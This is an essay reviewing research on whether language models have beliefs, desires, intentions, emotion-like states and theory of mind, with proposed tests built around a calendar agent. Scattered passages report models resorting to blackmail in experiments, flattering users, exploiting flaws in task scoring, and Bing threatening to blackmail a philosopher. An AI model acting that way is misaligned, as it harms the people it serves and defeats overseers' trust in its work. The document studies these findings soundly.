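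These models may not want the outcomes they choose, which is the obvious conclusion, or they may want them but not believe that a sponsor exists. A desire leads to effort only if the agent believes that effort will help. The last row of the table is some evidence against the second explanation, because harmful prizes made the entries worse. But training may simply have taught models to respond badly to harmful text whether or not they believe it. Researchers could first measure how likely the model thinks it is that the prize is real, and then test whether preferred prizes improve the work of models that take the offer seriously.

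Among the models Zhou and Ackerman tested, which did not include the latest frontier models, fitted utilities predict very well which option a model will pick, but so far they don't predict how well it will work. An observer should therefore keep the two predictions separate. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues with similar results. Models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

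### Intentions and plans

Ana's agent may want to save her money and also want her to arrive rested, and these goals may favour different trains. Once it settles on the 8:40, it has an intention. On Bratman's account, an intention, unlike a desire, largely settles what to do, raises new questions about how to do it, and rules out conflicting options. An agent that intends to put Ana on the 8:40 should look for a taxi to the station and decline a breakfast meeting at nine.

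The agents in Smallville, the simulated town, have something that plays this role. An agent's daily plan goes into the same file as its observations and shapes what it does for the rest of the day, though the agent can revise the plan when something unexpected happens. So the plan outlasts the reasoning that produced it, whereas a passing preference may not.

Staying active for a long time is weaker evidence of intention, because someone can wander from one subject to another without intending very much. Wang and colleagues also gave models "free time" with a web browser and a command line, for up to ten turns. More capable models used more turns and made more use of the tools, but they also covered more topics in a session.

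We can test for an intention by showing the agent a train that is 50p cheaper after it has chosen the 8:40. If it compares every option afresh at each step, it will switch, and perhaps switch back when the price changes. An agent with an intention should ignore such small improvements but reconsider if the 8:40 is cancelled. We could also delete the plan from its file. If it continues with the 8:40, something else in its context or activations is maintaining the intention. If it starts again from the beginning, the intention depended on the file, and anyone who edits the file can change what the agent intends.

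The chatbot that played twenty questions without settling on an object would fail this kind of test, but the model that planned to end a line with "rabbit" did much better. So it seems best to attribute intentions for particular tasks, after checking that something in the system maintains them from one step to the next.

### Can we just ask the model?

Asking a model about its desires and intentions may not reveal them. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked, although its choices imply that it does. The denial might be an answer learned in training, or the ranking might appear only when someone forces a choice. In either case, we couldn't predict the choices from the denial.

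Wang and colleagues mention a study by Huang and others in which different models described their values almost identically, far more so than people do, but often behaved in ways that didn't match those descriptions. If every model describes itself the same way, the descriptions can't help us predict how the models' behaviour will differ. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers elicit them.

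An accurate report isn't enough to show self-knowledge. A model may say it is thinking about volcanoes because its last three sentences were about volcanoes, and anyone reading the transcript could say the same. We also need to know whether the internal state caused the report. Concept injection tests this directly. Researchers add the activations associated with a concept, such as volcanoes, while the model processes an unrelated prompt, so they know the right answer when they ask the model whether it notices anything.

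*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses experiments by Jack Lindsey which suggest that some frontier models can, under restricted conditions, report and even control an internal state, with the state itself causing the report. But the ability is unreliable and depends on the prompt, and Zare also denies that it establishes a unified model of the self.

An unreliable ability can still be useful, if we know how it fails. As an invented example, suppose researchers inject a concept in half of their trials. The model reports one in 20% of those trials and in 1% of the others. When it does report a concept, the chance that there was one is

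0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 95%

When this model reports noticing nothing, there is still about a 45% chance that there was something to notice. We could therefore take its reports of noticing something seriously but learn almost nothing when it reports nothing. A different pattern of errors would call for the opposite policy, so an observer has to measure the rates of both false alarms and misses.

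Even then, a model that can name an injected concept might still misreport why it chose one drug over another, as models often did in Freedman and Toni's experiment. I would treat a model's explanation of itself as a hypothesis to test. If the explanation is that it refused the client because Ana was busy, we can clear her diary and check whether it still refuses.

### Emotion-like states

Two instances of a language model might have the same beliefs about a failing program and the same goal of getting it to work, yet one cheats and the other doesn't. If they were people, we might explain the difference by saying that one was desperate. Some evidence now suggests that a similar explanation could work for a language model.

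Zare reports that Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these worked across many contexts. Similar emotions had similar representations, which varied mainly with how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. Altering these representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users, or exploited flaws in the way a task was scored. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and don't infer that the model feels anything.

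Zare judges the evidence by Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. It is strongest on use, because altering the states changes behaviour. It is weaker on coherence, because nobody has systematically tested whether the representations stay the same when a situation is reworded. Nobody has established uniformity across subjects. Accuracy doesn't apply in the ordinary way, because fear isn't true or false, though it can be appropriate or inappropriate to the danger.

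It is also unclear whose emotion the model represents. It represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other person's, and its representations of the speaker's emotion overlap with those for emotions in stories about third parties. A model may therefore represent fear because a character is afraid. Zare concedes that models might have inherited the whole arrangement from human writing, and that steering doesn't refute this, because a model can use knowledge of emotions to predict text. To show that an emotion belonged to the agent, researchers would need to find that it changed with the agent's own history and circumstances in ways that the training text didn't fully explain.

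Zare's main argument is that functional emotions don't add up to character, in the sense of a stable organisation of emotional dispositions. Character, on this view, has three further requirements:

- The system has something at stake. A battery-powered robot can't ignore an empty battery, whereas a language model can ignore a sentence about one.
- Its past changes it. A courageous person has become so through repeated encounters with danger, and looking up an old transcript isn't the same.
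- It has a lasting model of itself that ties its history to its values, so that they are more than instructions anyone can replace.

A model can produce a grateful reply because somebody has just helped it. But according to Zare, models generally lack a lasting sense of obligation that comes from remembering the help and making it part of their own commitments.

Zare supports this with evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer, and that researchers can turn character traits up or down by altering activations. The first finding matters a lot for prediction, but the second seems to me to prove less, because drugs and brain injuries can change people's characters too. I also doubt that an observer needs all three requirements. If an assistant persona refuses harmful requests across thousands of conversations, we can predict the next refusal without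 knowing whether the system has anything at stake. Zare would call this a persona rather than a character. The important question is whether it stays stable under pressure and when nobody is there to approve.

### How the states work together

A list of states doesn't yet predict anything. We also need a rule for how evidence changes beliefs and a rule for how beliefs and desires lead to action. The usual action rule says that an agent chooses the option *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome *o* weighted by how likely it is:

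EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Suppose Ana's agent is deciding whether to book a room for her to meet her supplier. The room costs £20, and having nowhere to meet him would cost her £100. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that he will come, so the expected cost of not booking is £90, and it should book. Then it receives a message saying that his van has broken down. The chance of receiving such a message is 1% if he is coming and 81% if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he will come falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081), or 10%. The expected cost of not booking is now £10, so the agent should not book.

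If it books the room anyway, any part of this account could be wrong. It may have underreacted to the message, it may dread leaving Ana without a room more than we assumed, or it may have formed an intention to book and stopped paying attention. We can test the first explanation by asking it how likely the supplier is to come, the second by raising the price of the room, and the third by sending the message before it has made any plan.

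Real models follow neither rule exactly. Since they aren't consistently Bayesian, an observer should use whatever updating rule fits a particular model, even a crude one. The evidence for the action rule is better than one might expect. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, belief and desire combined roughly as the formula requires when the models valued a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that outcome was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

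Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Predicting that a model will name that option is far better than guessing when there are many paintings to choose from, but the prediction is still often wrong.

Intentions and emotions complicate the rule. An agent with an intention doesn't recalculate everything at each step, so the theory has to specify what would make the agent reconsider. An emotion-like state might change how much the agent cares about a risk, or how readily it takes a forbidden shortcut. Intentions and emotions are worth adding to the theory only if they improve predictions in new cases.

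So the observer should say beforehand what would count against the description. If Ana's agent chooses a different train when she lists the same trains in a different order, its preferences between trains don't explain the choice. If its ranking disappears when it is allowed to answer "no preference", the observer shouldn't use the ranking to predict what it will pursue on its own. And if it refuses one client a Friday slot but gives the same slot to another a minute later, though nothing relevant has changed, the observer should look for a simpler rule or admit that the choice was partly random.

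### Do human categories mislead us?

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng (2026) argue that categories derived from humans mislead research on language models. Experiments on preferences illustrate this worry. People who want something usually choose it, work harder for it, are pleased to get it, and can say that they want it. Researchers who measure a model's choices are tempted to assume the rest. But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, choosing something did not come with working harder for it, and GPT-4o's denials suggest that a model can also choose something without being able to say that it wants it.

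Labels can mislead in a similar way. "Leisure" suggests rest from labour, but Wang and colleagues found only a preference for questions that elicit a certain kind of writing. They also measured effort by the number of tokens a model produced, which they admit may be a poor measure if models experience exertion in a more complex way. A researcher without the concept of tedium might have sorted the tasks by how exactly a program can check the answers, and so tested a different explanation.

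Still, the human concept of wanting led Zhou and Ackerman to look for effort. Without the idea that people try harder for what they want, nobody would have had a reason to offer a language model a prize. The concept did harm only where people assumed that a model with one part of it had all the others. The remedy is to test each part separately and, where a model has some parts without others, to use narrower terms, such as "choice ranking" for what Mazeika's method measures. An engineer who reads that a model has a high choice ranking for saving pandas will expect it to pick the pandas when offered two options, but not to write a better essay in order to save them.

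## Can AI systems tell what others know and believe?

Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, is another human category that covers several abilities, and a language model might have some of them without the others. An adult who can say where Sally will look for her marble can usually also say whether Sally knows where it is, and will take this into account when dealing with her. If we say a model has theory of mind because it answered one such question correctly, we are predicting that it has the other abilities too. It should answer correctly whether or not the character saw what happened, and however we word the story. It should also use the answer when predicting or choosing an action.

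### The claims of 2023

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave it a modern version of the Sally story. Alice puts a photo in one folder of a shared Dropbox, and Bob moves it to another without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look in the folder where she had left it. Michal Kosinski used a wider range of false-belief tasks and reported that by June GPT-4 did as well as six-year-old children. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to write better text. The philosopher Tiehen recounts these results in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, along with a later one in which GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82% on questions involving six nested levels of thoughts about thoughts.

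Tomer Ullman found in the same year that small changes to the tasks made GPT-3.5 much less accurate. If the basket and the box were made of glass, for example, Sally could see where her marble is, and a model that still answered "the basket" would probably be repeating the ending of a famous story. Ullman tested a weaker model than GPT-4, and other researchers have since tried to rule out memorised answers. But his result suggested that a good test needs unfamiliar stories, including some in which the character's belief is true.

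### True beliefs and the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave a set of stories with these controls to 17 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David watches her move it in half of the versions and is out in the other half. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "garage" or "fridge". They also varied which place the story mentions first. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, which made 192 tests.

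Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. The choice of verb also made a big difference. The table gives the accuracy of the four sizes of OLMo 2 before assistant training. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check that the stories weren't in it.

| Character's belief | Last sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
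|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

A model that always named the old location would be right about every false belief and wrong about every true one. The model with 13 billion weights comes close to doing this when the sentence says "thinks". It scores 94% on false beliefs but averages 56% over true and false beliefs, hardly better than guessing, so a test of only false beliefs would have overstated its ability.

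Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the models have learned a pattern from how people talk. If we agree that the wine is in the fridge, we tend to say that David *knows* it is there, and we save "thinks" for when we have doubts. A model may therefore learn to follow "thinks" with a place where the object isn't. To test this, they measured how the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model differed between story endings with "thinks" and endings with "goes to get", then added or subtracted that difference while the model read other stories. When they added it to stories with "goes to get", the model got better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. When they subtracted it from stories with "thinks", the model got better at true beliefs. An observer who knows about this pattern can predict the model's answers better than one who says only that it has, or lacks, a theory of mind.

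*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same stories. In 14 of them (34%), the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models were right 56.4% of the time on average, and the best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better.

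People also showed the "thinks" habit, about as strongly as a typical model, so they could in principle have learned it from language alone. But no model responded as strongly as people did to whether the character had seen the move, although the models were trained on far more text than most people could read in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues conclude that human mindreading may well depend on something besides the statistics of language, perhaps social interaction or an innate ability.

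The best models may not show this gap. Both studies left out the leading commercial systems, and both scored models only on the next word, so models trained to reason had no chance to do so before answering. That may be why Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training for reasoning made models worse on false-belief tasks when the last sentence used "goes to get".

### Stronger models and harder stories

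Stronger models do very well on simple stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories in which a character sees one painter act but not another, and tests whether a model can infer what she believes. Three models with 3 billion weights failed, and three with 7 billion succeeded whichever painter acted last. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Claude did better on altered tasks when it could reason first. However, models' reasoning sometimes identified the task as a classic false-belief test, so they may have relied on descriptions of the test in their training data.

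Models have more trouble when nobody mentions beliefs. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected stories from the internet and used GPT-5 to help ensure that each contained an important fact that one character couldn't know. In one story, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deep in the brush, Rufus stops beside somebody who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark, who can't know this, checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether he will go and look for Rufus or call an ambulance.

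Two people who answered a sample of the 500 questions got 92% right. Claude 4.5 Opus got 69% right, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and GPT-5.4 61%, while most open-weight models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. All three companies have since released stronger models. In a second task, the models had to spot stories in which a character acts on information she couldn't have. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 68% and people 76%. The human figures come from so few questions that this 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 23-point gap on the first task is hard to explain by chance.

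Yang and colleagues infer that models don't understand how people's actions depend on what they know. Yet when the researchers told the models to pay attention to what each character knew, accuracy on the first task rose by 14.8 points on average, and the best model reached 85%. That instruction can't teach a model much about minds, so it seems that many models can track what characters know but often don't unless told to.

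Fiction may also encourage the mistake. Writers seldom mention a bleeding stranger unless somebody is about to find him, so a model trained on thousands of stories may be predicting how such a story usually continues instead of what Mark would do next. Researchers could test this by presenting the same events as entries in a police log.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern across the field. Models match people on static tests, and their internal representations of beliefs can help cause their answers. But the connection between these representations and planning is brittle, and often works only when the prompt activates it. So a strong model will probably answer correctly if we ask what Mark knows, but it is less likely to allow for his ignorance when we don't ask.

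### Is knowledge easier than belief?

People and monkeys seem to track knowledge before belief, but belief may be easier for language models to track. Yang and colleagues point out that a false-belief story mentions both the old location and the new one, so a model can pick the old one. When Mark doesn't know a fact, the story gives no alternative to pick, and the model has to disregard the fact even though it is stated in the text. Yang and colleagues start by claiming that apes can't track what others know, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which apes relied on a better-informed competitor.

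With Phillips and Norby's maps, ignorance should be the simpler case, because we only have to remove something from our own map. But a language model may not be able to remove something from its context as easily. Once the text mentions the bleeding stranger, that mention can influence every word that follows, and the model may have to do extra work to keep him out of a prediction about Mark.

*OmniToM* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It tests whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can list what each character in a story believes. Judging who had access to which facts was one of their weaker skills, with scores between 56% and 75%. But when models had to list the characters' beliefs, classic false-belief stories were often among the easier ones. Some models credited a character with knowing about something that happened while she was away, even though they answered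 every ordinary question about the story correctly.

None of these experiments directly tests which ability comes first, because the questions about knowledge also differ from the questions about belief in other ways. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older benchmark about where things are and 61% on the questions about people like Mark. But the older benchmark's stories are less than half as long, and its questions aren't about what anyone will do.

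Researchers could test whether a model learns to answer questions about knowledge or belief first by using the same short stories to ask both whether Sally knows where the marble is and where she thinks it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues have already tested false beliefs on 50 snapshots of OLMo taken during its training, and researchers could put both questions to those snapshots. They would need to include many stories in which Sally's belief is true. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to associate "thinks" with false beliefs could appear to understand belief early.

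### "Do I believe that?"

Models also have trouble with the beliefs of the person they are talking to. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others follow the pattern "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", or ask the same about somebody called Mary. The correct answer is yes even if X is false. Models answered yes for 80.7% of other people's false beliefs but only 54.4% of the user's own. They also had a weak grasp of the rule that only truths can be known.

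James Zou, who worked on the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction *he believes* they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

The later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), GPT-4o and the models released after it were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief belonged to a third person, Mary, the newer models did only 1.6% worse on false beliefs than on true ones, so they can't simply lack the idea of a false belief.

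Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer a better explanation. They think the models mistakenly check whether the claim is true instead of reporting what the user believes. They tested ten newer open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

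They then told the models not to check facts. Accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. It fell to 37.2% when they told the models that they *must* check facts. This is good evidence that most of the failures come from a tendency to correct people rather than an inability to represent what people believe. But even when told not to check facts, the models got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong, and the experiment didn't include the leading commercial models.

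When an AI system misreports someone's false belief, the cause matters a lot for predicting its behaviour. Suppose a psychiatrist is dictating notes to an AI assistant about a patient who says he believes his tablets are poisoned. If the assistant can't represent false beliefs, we would expect it to record this one wrongly whatever the psychiatrist did. If it can represent them but corrects people too readily, an instruction to record what the patient says should usually prevent the error.

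### Does theory of mind require causal understanding?

Tiehen thinks that even perfect scores on such tests wouldn't show that language models have theory of mind. His argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing something and bringing it about. According to church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day between 1600 and 1836 if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who found this don't credit the prayers. Droughts there tended to end in rain, and they also made people pray. In Pearl's notation:

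P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

Here "do(prayer)" means that somebody makes the church pray regardless of the weather. Records of prayer and weather can't show whether this would bring rain, because they could look the same whether or not the prayers worked. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Standard deep learning models start with none, so in his view they can't understand causation. Tiehen adds that theory of mind is a theory about causes, since it claims, for example, that beliefs and desires together cause actions, and he concludes that language models don't have one.

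Tiehen also concludes that a system without the concept of belief can't assert anything. To assert something is, roughly, to try to make your hearer believe it by getting her to recognise that you are trying to, and this requires the concept of belief. If he is right, Ana's calendar agent can't assert that her supplier is coming on Tuesday, so it can't lie to her about it either.

Pearl's premise is the easiest to doubt. The text that a model learns from includes reports of experiments and plain statements about what causes what, unlike a table of prayers and rainfall. Most people know that smoking causes cancer only because somebody told them. Tiehen could reply that a model merely learns which words go with "causes". The obvious way to tell this from real understanding is to test whether the model can predict the effects of interventions it has never read about. Some systems can also intervene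 for themselves, as a coding agent does when it changes one line of a program and runs it again, so Pearl's point applies most clearly to systems that can only observe.

The premise that theory of mind is a causal theory can also be disputed. Some philosophers think we understand other people by using our own minds to simulate theirs, a view that Tiehen sets aside. He also mentions that Pearl and Dana Mackenzie suspect that most animals can't get beyond association, though he isn't sure they are right. If they are, the macaques that stole from the silent box when nobody was watching either had no theory of mind or had one without understanding causes.

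Tiehen also explains how models could do well on the tests without a theory of mind. A child has to infer other people's beliefs, which she can't see, whereas a model can learn from text which other words go with words like "belief" and "pain". The "thinks" habit fits this explanation. But the largest OLMo model was right about 83% of false beliefs and 75% of true ones with sentences like "David goes to get the wine from the", which contains no word for a mental state. To account for this, Tiehen would have to say that the model has also learned how descriptions of what people see go with descriptions of where they look, and that starts to resemble a rough theory of how people behave.

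Tiehen's other argument is that theory of mind is so useful that a model which had it should constantly be using it outside the tests to get what it wants, by lying, pleading, making threats or trading information. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it took no steps to do so. Tiehen accepts that if models regularly lied or threatened blackmail in pursuit of their goals, this would be far better evidence of theory of mind than any benchmark.

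There is now some evidence that models can act on what others know and believe. Models have resorted to blackmail in experiments, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether they can plan actions that lead somebody to hold a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 outscored people by about 25 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people. Two older and smaller Claude models almost always failed. Somebody had set the goal in these experiments, so they don't show that models use such abilities routinely.

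Models rarely threaten or lie in ordinary use, but this is weak evidence that they lack theory of mind, because threats and lies may not serve any goal they have. A kind nurse may understand exactly what her patients believe and never threaten them.

It would be fairer to look for helpful uses of the same ability. Suppose Ana moves a meeting to another room, and her agent can see that one client received the email about it and another didn't. If the agent tracks what each client knows, it should write only to the one who missed the email. If it writes to both, it may just be following a rule to tell everybody. Ana could then arrange for the first client's copy to bounce and see whether the agent now writes to that client too.
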